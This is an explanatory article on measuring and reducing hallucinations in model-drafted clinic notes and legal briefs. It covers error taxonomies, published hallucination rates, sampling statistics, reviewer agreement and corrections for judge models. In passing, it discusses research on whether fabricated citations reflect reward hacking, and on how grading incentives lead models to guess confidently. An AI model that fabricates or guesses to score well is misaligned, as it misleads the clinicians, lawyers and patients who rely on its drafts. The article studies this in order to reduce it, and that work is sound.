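# Scoring and reducing hallucination risk in clinical and legal drafting with language models

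## What hallucination risk means in clinical and legal drafting

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Hospitals and law firms now use them to draft clinic notes, discharge summaries, research memos and court filings, which a professional then reads, corrects and signs. Some sentences in these drafts, usually called hallucinations, have no support in the patient's record or in the law. Scoring hallucination risk means estimating how often hallucinations occur in a given use, how much harm they could do, and which parts of a draft a person should check first. By early 2026, lawyers and people representing themselves had submitted AI-generated hallucinations to courts in close to 1,000 documented cases, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*.

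### Two invented drafts

A 58-year-old woman sees her doctor about knee pain. She mentions that she takes ibuprofen most days and had a stomach ulcer four years ago. Software transcribes the recorded conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a clinic note. Under "Current medications", the note lists ibuprofen and "amlodipine 5 mg daily", a blood pressure drug that nobody mentioned. The note also omits the ulcer.

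The second draft is a brief arguing that a supplier validly ended a contract by email. It states that "Notice by email satisfies a written-notice clause" and cites *Harlow v. Dent Freight*. Suppose the case exists and the citation leads to the right page, but the judge accepted the email only because that contract allowed it, and did not decide whether email is enough when a contract doesn't mention it.

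The amlodipine line is a hallucination, meaning a statement in a draft that its source does not support or that is false about the world. The source is the material the draft must agree with. For the note, this is the transcript, and for the brief, it is case law, plus the client's file for the account of what the supplier did. A statement is grounded if the source given or cited for it supports it. The *Harlow* sentence is misgrounded because its source is real but does not support it. The missing ulcer is an omission, meaning relevant source content that the draft leaves out. It may well be the most dangerous error in the note, since ibuprofen can make ulcers bleed.

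Disagreeing with the source and being false about the world are different failures. Suppose the woman does take amlodipine, as her pharmacy's records show, but forgot to mention it. The line is then true but still a hallucination relative to the transcript, because the model had no basis for it and the next such line could be wrong. If she gives the wrong dose for her ibuprofen and the note copies it, the note is grounded but false. Researchers often call the first a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality, as *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* does. Developers also test for them separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes one evaluation for factual hallucinations and another for "input hallucinations". A good result on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence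 that a model will write faithful notes from a transcript.

In legal drafting, a statement that misreports what a court decided is nearly always both unfaithful to its source and factually wrong, because the court's opinion is the source and also determines what is true. The client's own story can be wrong in the file, so a draft can repeat it faithfully and still be false.

### From source to signature

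A full drafting workflow runs in this order:

source → retrieval → model → verifier → threshold → human reviewer → signed document

The source material can contain errors before the model starts drafting. Speech recognition can turn one drug name into another, a medication list can be two years out of date, and a case database can contain an opinion that a higher court has since overruled. A draft that repeats one of these errors is grounded in its source but still wrong. Comparing the draft with that source will not reveal the error, so finding it requires a second source or a person who knows the patient or the area of law.

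Retrieval is the search that picks the documents the model will write from. A note on one short consultation barely needs it, since the whole transcript fits into the model's input, but a discharge summary after a long admission needs it, as does a legal memo. If the search misses the controlling case, the model writes from whatever else the search returned. Commercial legal research tools query a case-law database before answering and still hallucinate. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that access to the database does not guarantee that the tool retrieved the right case.

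The model itself can add something that no document contains, as with the amlodipine, or misread a document it has, as with *Harlow*. Including the source in the input does not fully prevent these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work in which models had to judge whether a premise supports a statement. Their answers sometimes depended on whether the statement had appeared in the training text rather than on the premise. A bias like this could lead a model to add a common drug at a standard dose.

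A verifier is a program or second model that checks the draft against the source, usually after splitting the draft into claims, which are statements that can be checked separately. It should catch the amlodipine, because nothing in the transcript matches it. It may catch *Harlow*, but not if it only confirms that the case exists. It will miss the ulcer if it only checks the draft's claims, because the draft leaves the ulcer out. Finding omissions requires checking whether facts in the source appear in the draft. Verifiers also flag some correct sentences and pass some incorrect ones.

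The system then compares the verifier's score with a threshold and flags, removes or withholds any sentence that reaches it. If the amlodipine line scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7, the doctor sees the line unmarked and gets no benefit from the verifier's score. A lower threshold flags more hallucinations but also produces more false alarms, so the review workload grows. If the system deletes sentences instead of flagging them, too low a threshold also causes omissions by removing true statements.

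The human reviewer can catch every kind of error mentioned so far, including errors in the source, because the doctor was in the room and the lawyer can read *Harlow*. But how well reviewers do depends heavily on how the draft looks, and a line like "Amlodipine 5 mg daily" looks ordinary even when it is wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that users easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss plausible citations and errors in mostly correct summaries, and that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch serious mistakes.

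Once someone signs a document, it becomes a source for later ones. If a signed clinic note lists amlodipine by mistake, the next doctor will read it in the record, and the next model's draft will count as grounded when it repeats the drug. A clinic note has no adversary to check it, whereas the opposing lawyer and the judge may look up a citation in a brief and may seek or impose sanctions.

### Why models write unsupported statements

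The best-known explanation of hallucination comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that training and grading reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Their argument has one part for each stage of training. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

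In the first stage, pretraining, the model fits the statistics of a large text collection. The fitted model will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection is true. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above some cutoff, and invalid otherwise. False statements above the cutoff count as sorting mistakes, and they are also statements that the model is fairly likely to write. Bad sorting therefore implies bad writing:

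$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model's output is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the sorting task ("is it valid?"), where half the statements are valid and half are errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and errors. $\delta$ is the gap between the probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training distribution. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is small, and pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. The model's output error rate is then at least about twice its sorting error rate.

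Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard for language models to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. References to published work are also a prominent source of hallucinations, even though books and articles are mentioned in many places and so, by this reasoning, should cause fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same is presumably true of case citations.

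Later training stages remove many of these errors. For the ones that survive, the explanation is the way developers score tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so choosing models on such scores favors guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs $L$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive only when

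$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L=1$ the model should answer only above 50% confidence, and with $L=9$ only above 90%.

One of their experiments shows this incentive. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstain when it judged its two answers inconsistent. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the more careful version lower. The share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%, as calculated from the published scores.

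Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for an invented drug when the full transcript is in the model's input, but the explanation based on incentives applies better to drafting. A note template has a medication field, and a grader who likes complete-looking notes will reward a model for filling it. The drafting equivalent of "I don't know" is the entry "not mentioned". The right penalty for a wrong entry also depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this for questions in general, where a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

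In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that incentives are secondary because the transformer, the network design behind current language models, captures associations between words but cannot detect that a statement lacks a basis. On their view, only an external check can eliminate hallucination. Such a check, which they call a Licensing Oracle, prevented all false answers in their own tests. This is good evidence that external checking can work, but much weaker evidence that changing the incentives cannot. In the 2026 experiments, models abstained more when they were told they would get more credit for abstaining. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call that another learned text pattern, but a learned pattern is enough for a drafting tool if it appears at the right moments. It did not do so reliably, since at the two highest penalties all four models would have scored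 better by never answering.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model, however it is trained, can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues object that a program which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. That is correct, but such a program could not draft a legal brief. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes what seems the most plausible position, that some baseline rate of hallucination is unavoidable and current grading practices raise it.

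The incentive account still lacks a direct causal test. Naboulsi put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different training stages. Asking for citations raised fabrication in the versions with later-stage training but not in those with pretraining alone, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Rewarding answers for looking well sourced could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary instruction-following, and Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven". Either way, a lawyer who tells a model with later-stage training to cite authority for every proposition should expect more citations to check, including more fake ones.

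OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for such errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on this deliberately difficult set do not represent ordinary use, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. Newer models also still face a trade-off between guessing and abstaining. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without documents, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Neither test involves drafting from a patient's record or a case file, so a hospital or law firm cannot determine its own risk from these reports.

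### Two numbers called a risk score

People use "hallucination risk score" to mean two things. A system risk score estimates how often hallucinations occur across a whole workflow and how much harm they could do. Reviewers label a sample of drafts, count the errors and weight them by potential harm. A hospital would use this score to decide whether to adopt a tool, or whether to keep it after the vendor changes the model. The software computes a draft risk score for one draft, sentence or claim as it is produced, and the score should rise with the chance that the text is hallucinated. The doctor uses it to decide what to check.

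Knowing the hallucination rate does not give you draft risk scores, or vice versa. If a clinic produces 1,000 notes a week of 30 sentences each, and 1% of sentences are hallucinated, it should expect about 300 hallucinated sentences a week, but the rate doesn't show which ones. A good draft risk score would rank those 300 near the top. However, a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of error, so the average score over all 30,000 sentences may not match the 1% rate.

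A system's risk score should account for how harmful its hallucinations are as well as how often they occur. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 model-written notes and found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 84 were major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. That is about one major hallucination for every five notes. In law, the equivalent is an error that could change an argument or an outcome. The 1.47% is an average across 18 experimental set-ups, some far worse than others, so it is not the rate of any one product.

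A simple way to combine the ingredients is

$$R=\sum_k f_k\,(1-c_k)\,h_k$$

where $f_k$ is how often errors of kind $k$ occur per 100 drafts, $c_k$ is the chance that a verifier or reviewer catches one before signature, and $h_k$ is a weight for the harm it would do. Suppose tool A makes ten trivial errors per 100 notes, tool B invents one drug per 100 notes, and reviewers catch half of each. If the clinic judges an invented drug to be 50 times as harmful as a trivial error, A scores 5 and B scores 25. B makes a tenth of the errors and carries five times the risk. The answer depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgment, and on $c_k$, which is lowest for errors that look normal.

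Omissions need a separate estimate because a tool can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. If the woman's note had no medication list, it would contain no invented amlodipine, but the next doctor would not learn about the ibuprofen.

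## Deciding what counts as an error and how to count it

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences they checked in clinical notes. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found them in 42% of summaries. Both teams used versions of GPT-4 from June 2023. Most of the gap comes from decisions the teams made before anyone labelled a draft: what to compare the draft with, which mismatches to count as errors, and what to divide the count by.

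### Error types in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues count a sentence in a note as a hallucination if the consultation transcript contains no evidence for it. They sort hallucinations into four types. The counts below are theirs, and the examples come from the invented knee-pain visit.

| Type | Meaning | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The transcript has no evidence for the statement | 82 | "Amlodipine 5 mg daily" |
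| Negation | The note denies a relevant fact from the visit | 56 | "No history of stomach ulcer" |
| Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | 33 | "Takes ibuprofen for stomach pain" |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 | "Knee pain due to osteoarthritis" |

An unsupported causal claim can be harder to spot than a fabricated drug because it may link two things that the patient and doctor did discuss. A quick search for matching words then seems to confirm it. Negations worried Asgari and colleagues most. They appeared mainly in the plan section, and a later reader who sees two contradictory statements may not know which is true.

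Omissions are a separate category, divided into three groups. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned current problems, 35% concerned background (past illnesses, medications, allergies, and family and social history), and 10% concerned information and plans. The woman's ulcer belongs to background.

One mistake can fit both categories. In an example from the study's preprint, a patient reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note said "No other significant symptoms". Asgari and colleagues list this as a major negation, but the note also leaves out both symptoms. Reviewers may count the same mistake twice unless the labelling rules give one category priority.

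### Correct and grounded answers in law

Legal research tools cite authority for their answers, so a definition of error for them has to cover the citations too. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, first label an answer correct if it is factually accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any false statement, even an immaterial one. They then label each correct answer grounded if its key statements cite legal sources that support them and apply to the question, misgrounded if a cited source does not support the statement or does not apply, and ungrounded if a key statement has no citation.

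An answer counts as accurate only if it is both correct and grounded. It is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is ungrounded or the tool refuses to answer. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete.

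Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it agrees with the documents the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues also require those documents to be the governing law, so an answer that accurately reports a case from the wrong state is misgrounded. This definition suits lawyers, who are equally misled whether the search or the model failed.

Vendors have used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the links did lead to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet the same standard if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question.

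Their definition measures answers against current law, which suits legal research questions. They note that summarizing documents or analyzing contracts needs a definition based on the tool's input. A firm that uses a model to summarize witness testimony would do better with the clinical definition, because the summary should report what the witness said even if the witness was wrong.

### Where the definitions disagree

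A model sometimes writes down a reasonable inference that the doctor never voiced. One note in the study by Asgari and colleagues described a patient's chronic cough as "possibly exacerbated by smoking". The reviewer commented that nobody had said this but that it was accurate, and the sentence still counted as a minor fabrication. That is strict, but the note records the doctor's judgment, and the doctor had not made that judgment. A clinic that wants its software to suggest assessments could label such sentences separately and publish the error rate with and without them.

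Inference is harder to avoid in legal drafting, since no earlier case decides how the law applies to a new client. Under the legal definition, a correct inference with no citation is incomplete. It becomes a hallucination if the draft cites a case that doesn't support it. When no court has decided the point, reviewers may disagree about whether the inference is correct.

The legal definition counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. Even if email satisfies most written-notice clauses, the sentence citing *Harlow* is a hallucination because *Harlow* did not decide that. The clinical scheme has no label for this error, since the notes contained no citations. Testers of a tool that links each line of a note to a passage in the transcript would have to add one.

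Refusals mostly affect the denominator of the hallucination rate. Suppose a legal tool refuses 60 of 100 questions, hallucinates on 20 and answers 20 well. It hallucinates on 20% of questions but in 50% of its answers, and a vendor could truthfully publish either figure. Wording can also determine whether a response counts as a refusal. When a question rests on a false premise, Magesh and colleagues count "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. In a clinical note, "not mentioned" is correct if nobody raised the subject, but if the patient did mention a penicillin allergy, that entry is an omission and arguably a negation too.

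In law, presenting an outdated rule as current counts as a hallucination. For example, LexisNexis's tool gave the "undue burden" standard as the current test for abortion restrictions. That was the rule under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* until the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool linked to a different case that was real and still valid but had described the old rule, so a link check would have passed the answer. Testers therefore need a dated answer key that they update when the law changes. Magesh and colleagues also treat a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, though they concede that such a case can help a lawyer start their research.

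Under the clinical definition, a note that repeats a doctor's outdated dose limit contains no hallucination, because the transcript supports it.

### What the Asgari study did and found

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each producing 25 notes, mostly with GPT-4 from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They recruited 50 doctors as reviewers. Two reviewers checked each note sentence by sentence against the transcript, with software highlighting the closest matches, and then searched the transcript for relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

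The reviewers found 191 hallucinated sentences, which gave the 1.47% hallucination rate. They also found that the notes omitted relevant content from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. Of these errors, 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions were major.

Omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations, with 3.8 per note compared with 0.42. The ratio between those percentages is only a little over two because hallucinations were counted against the sentences in the note, which averaged 29, and omissions against the sentences in the transcript, which averaged 110. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, because 44% of them were major compared with 17% of omissions. This is true of a single error, but across all the notes there were more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

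The experiments compared prompts (the instructions given to the model) and ways of organizing the work. The table shows the five experiments with the most complete published counts.

| Experiment | Method | Hallucinations (major) | Omissions (major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt with a note template | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
| 8 | Revised template and detailed style rules | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
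| 5 | Extract facts first, then write the note | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
| 6 | Output in fixed data fields | 4 (split not given) | 191 (61) |
| 11 | Fixed fields, style rules and set headings | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |

The prompt in experiment 3 warned the model that every decision was "life or death". The prompt in experiment 8 dropped the warning, asked for a standard clinical note format, told the model to record symptoms the patient had denied, and offered "unknown" as a status for problems when the transcript didn't give one. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, a 75% reduction, but if the two prompts were equally good, five errors would still split at least this unevenly about three times in eight. Minor hallucinations rose from five to seven. The evidence that the new prompt reduced omissions is much stronger, although so many things changed at once that we can't tell which change helped.

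Experiments 6 to 11 tell a similar story. Adding style rules and limiting the headings eliminated all 61 major omissions, while hallucinations barely moved.

In the fact-extraction step of experiment 5, the model broke the transcript into short facts, and it then wrote the note from them. Compared with experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions nearly doubled. A likely reason is that the short facts lost their context, and the model could not recover it when it wrote the note. Because the experiment split up the source before drafting, it gives little evidence about splitting a finished draft into claims to check them.

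In another experiment, notes written by doctors contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Because human notes also contain errors, a fair comparison should put them through the same review.

The fact-extraction experiment raises the 1.47% average considerably, because it produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. If its notes were of average length, about 7.5% of their sentences were hallucinated, compared with 1.1% in the other experiments and about 0.4% in experiment 11. The total of 450 notes also appears to include 25 that doctors wrote and 25 based on a different public dataset, ACI-Bench.

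All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells note-writing software, when they wrote the paper, and the company's senior clinicians made the final decisions on labels. The team compared prompts on the same set of consultations, so the best scores probably overstate how well the winning prompts work. A fresh set of consultations would give a fairer estimate. The model is now more than three years old, and TORTUS's *CREOLA* says newer models likely make fewer errors.

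### From sentences to whole documents

A doctor signs a whole note, so the chance that a note contains at least one hallucination is often more useful than the sentence rate. If a note has $n$ sentences and each one is hallucinated with probability $p$, independently of the others, that chance is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.0147$ and $n = 29$, the result is about 35%, so a rate of one hallucination in 68 sentences means that about a third of notes contain at least one. At the same sentence rate, about 14% of ten-sentence notes would contain a hallucination, compared with 77% of hundred-sentence discharge summaries.

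The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but they usually don't. A confusing consultation or a bad prompt can produce several errors in one note, so the same total affects fewer notes. The fact-extraction notes averaged more than two hallucinations each. Estimating the share of notes affected separately for this group and the rest lowers the overall estimate to about 31%. The actual share cannot exceed 42%, because 191 hallucinations can affect at most 191 of the 450 notes.

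When reviewers label each answer as a whole, legal tools that write longer answers are also at a disadvantage. Magesh and colleagues observe that the tool with the highest hallucination rate also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, and so had more chances to include a false statement. Dividing errors by the number of claims would be fairer to that tool, though a lawyer could still use the rate per answer to see how often an answer needs correcting.

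The error rate depends on the size of the unit counted. "Takes ibuprofen and amlodipine daily" is one sentence containing two claims, so if one of the drugs is wrong, the error rate is 100% by sentence and 50% by claim. If one of the 40 citations in a brief is fake, the error rate is 2.5% by citation, but the judge has still received a brief that cites a fake case.

Different types of error may also need to be counted in different units. In *CARE*, a system that flags likely errors in medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) count a document as a failure if any hallucinated sentence goes unflagged. For omissions, they use the fraction that the system misses, on the grounds that one missed sentence in a long document should not count as a complete failure.

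### Explaining the 42%

Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 emergency visits by adults who were treated at a San Francisco hospital and sent home. They had GPT-4 summarize the clinician's note from each visit and told it to add nothing that was not in the note. The median note was about 800 words long, and the median summary was 235. Two emergency-medicine residents reviewed each summary. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. Only 33% had no errors. Summaries by the older GPT-3.5-turbo contained hallucinations 64% of the time.

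Here a hallucination is information that the original note does not contain. If the summary contradicts correct information in the note, the error is an inaccuracy. Reporting a negative examination result as positive therefore did not count toward the 42%, although Asgari and colleagues would have called it a hallucination.

Other choices raised the count. The software that the hospital used to remove identifying details from the notes had sometimes removed medical details too. GPT-4 filled these gaps with guesses, which account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations. In the most dangerous hallucination in the study, one of these guesses, GPT-4 gave a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. A hospital using unredacted notes would not see this kind of error, although it might see similar guesses wherever a record has blanks.

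Many of the other hallucinations were follow-up appointments or advice about when to return to the emergency department. The advice was often appropriate, but the clinician had not written it down. Not counting these items and the filled gaps would raise the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. But Asgari and colleagues also counted unstated advice, such as a plan to rest and continue with a painkiller, so this part of the definition explains little of the difference between the studies.

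The published counts allow a rough like-for-like comparison. Without the filled gaps, 33 hallucinations remain, which must be spread across 27 to 33 of the 100 summaries. Including the ten summaries with inaccuracies puts the share of summaries with an error between 27% and 43%. The estimate for the Asgari notes, 31% to 35%, lies inside that range. The unit of counting and the definition of an error can therefore explain the whole difference, and the unit accounts for most of it.

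This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was equally reliable in both tasks. The emergency summaries were short. If they had 15 to 20 sentences each, the 43 remaining errors would affect about 2% to 3% of sentences, up to twice the Asgari rate. That difference could come from the documents, the prompts or the reviewers.

A newer model does not guarantee a lower rate either. Bedi and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, write summaries for five medical tasks. GPT-5 checked every sentence and labelled 4.4% to 8.5% of them unsupported, depending on the task. The 4.4% rate was for notes from doctor-patient conversations, the task closest to that of Asgari and colleagues, and is three times the rate they found. At about 27 sentences per note, roughly 70% of notes would contain a hallucination if errors were independent. Clinicians who checked 46 documents from three of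 the tasks marked at least 5% of summary sentences as unsupported, so the higher rate is probably not due to GPT-5 labelling too strictly. The two studies used different models and prompts, and possibly different standards for calling a sentence "supported", so the higher rate does not show that Llama is less faithful than GPT-4.

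## Labelling drafts and estimating the error rate

Once a hospital or law firm has decided what counts as a hallucination, it can estimate its own error rate. It draws a sample of real drafts, has experts label them, measures how well the experts agree, and reports the rate with an uncertainty interval. It repeats this when the model or the prompt changes. The main difficulty is that a good system makes few errors, so reviewers read a great deal of correct text for each one they find.

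### Drawing the sample

The drafts should come from the cases the tool will handle, picked at random over several weeks. If doctors choose which notes to submit, they may submit the short ones they had time to read. Reviewers need the draft as the model wrote it, because the signed version already contains the doctor's corrections. They also need the exact source, any documents the search returned, the prompt and the model version. Without these records, nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or the search.

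A random sample may contain few hard cases. A hospital can oversample those if it weights the results afterwards. Suppose 10% of discharge summaries cover long admissions, but these make up half of the labelled sample, and reviewers find major errors in 8% of them and 2% of the rest. The weighted estimate of the hospital's major error rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%, compared with 5% if the results are left unweighted.

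### How many drafts to label

Suppose reviewers read 25 notes and find no major errors. If each note independently has probability $p$ of containing one, the chance of $n$ clean notes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean sample leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no major errors in n notes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 25 clean notes the bound is about 12%, so a tool that makes a major error in one note in nine on average could still pass. To claim a rate below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 clean notes. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

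When reviewers do find errors, the Wilson interval works better than the familiar plus-or-minus formula:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three bad notes in 100 give an interval from 1.0% to 8.5%, whereas the plus-or-minus formula puts the lower limit below zero.

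Comparing two prompts takes more drafts still. Asgari and colleagues' drop from four major hallucinations to one, which chance alone could explain, is an example. If the errors are independent, each of the five is like a coin toss between two equally good prompts, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

$$\frac{2\,(5+1)}{2^5} = 0.375,$$

so the two-sided p-value is about 0.38. With three times as many notes and the same rates, the split would be 12 to 3 and the p-value about 0.035.

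Errors cluster within notes, so the number of sentences reviewed overstates how much information the sample contains. If each note has $m$ sentences and the correlation between sentences in the same note is $\rho$, the effective sample size is the number of sentences divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 29 sentences per note and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 2.4, so 13,000 sentences provide about as much information as 5,400 independent ones.

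Resampling whole documents accounts for this without a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recomputed the rate, repeated this 10,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A hospital would resample notes, or patients if some have more than one note.

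### How well experts agree

Two experts should label each draft separately before a third settles their disagreements. The percentage of sentences on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability. Two reviewers who each mark 2% of sentences, with no overlap at all, still agree on 96%. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa or F1:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

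In kappa, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer marked the same share of sentences but chose them at random. In F1, $a$ is the number of sentences both reviewers marked, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers each reviewer marked alone. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement.

Bedi and colleagues published the full counts for two clinicians who labelled the same machine-written summaries.

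| Summaries of | Sentences | Marked by both / only first / only second | Raw agreement | F1 on "supported" | F1 on "hallucinated" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 465 | 24 / 8 / 4 | 97.4% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Hospital stays | 228 | 4 / 8 / 2 | 95.6% | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 79 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 98.7% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

For the hospital stays, F1 is 0.98 for agreement on supported sentences and 0.44 for agreement on hallucinated ones. The first figure is high because there are more than 200 supported sentences, and reporting it alone would hide how much the two clinicians disagreed. The first clinician found hallucinations in 5.3% of the sentences, about twice the 2.6% found by the second, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of reviewer. They also disagreed on whether the summary contained any hallucination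 for 6 of the 16 documents.

Kappa has a different weakness because it falls as errors become rarer, even when the rate of agreement stays the same. If half of the hospital-stay sentences had been hallucinated, the same 95.6% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.91. F1 and kappa are also unstable when there are few errors. If the second clinician had flagged one fewer sentence in the X-ray summaries, each would have dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.5. Publishing the counts lets readers see this.

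A study of a related error shows how much labels can depend on the reviewer. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) asked three physicians whether answers to clinical questions were unsafely overconfident, meaning they gave a definite diagnosis or plan without enough information. Two of the physicians agreed at a kappa of 0.92, but the third agreed with them only at 0.51 to 0.57. In another batch, Afrasyab discarded all of one physician's labels. That physician had marked 87.8% of answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in a different batch, and had given almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers. Comparing reviewers' rates as the labels arrive would catch such a problem early.

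For legal research, Magesh and colleagues reported 85.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.77 on whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. Hallucinations were common enough in their test for kappa to be informative. Most of their questions had known answers, though, and lawyers would probably agree less about whether a case supports a novel argument in a brief.

### Using a judge model to label drafts

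Expert labelling is slow, so many teams use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores model-written text. Its mistakes can be measured by its sensitivity, the share of hallucinated sentences it flags, and its specificity, the share of supported sentences it does not flag.

If 1.5% of 10,000 sentences are hallucinated, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 135 of the 150 hallucinated sentences and about 296 of the 9,850 supported ones. The observed rate would be 4.3%, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flags would be correct. This happens even though the judge is accurate on each kind of sentence, because supported sentences outnumber hallucinated ones by about 66 to 1.

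Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. They write it for the share of correct answers. For a hallucination rate it becomes

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of sentences the judge flagged. In the example, (0.043 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 recovers 1.5%.

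The result depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which the team must estimate from expert labels. The same 4.3% flag rate would mean a true rate of about 0.4% if the specificity were 96%, and about 2.6% if it were 98%. Experts who check 300 supported sentences can measure a specificity of 97% only to within about two percentage points. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty, but it will be wide for rare errors. If the judge flags nothing, the formula fails. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that only independent human labels can put a limit on the true rate in that case.

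Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, it uses a small expert-labelled sample to measure the judge's systematic error, and then removes that error from the judge's results on a much larger set. A refined version is

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{experts}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

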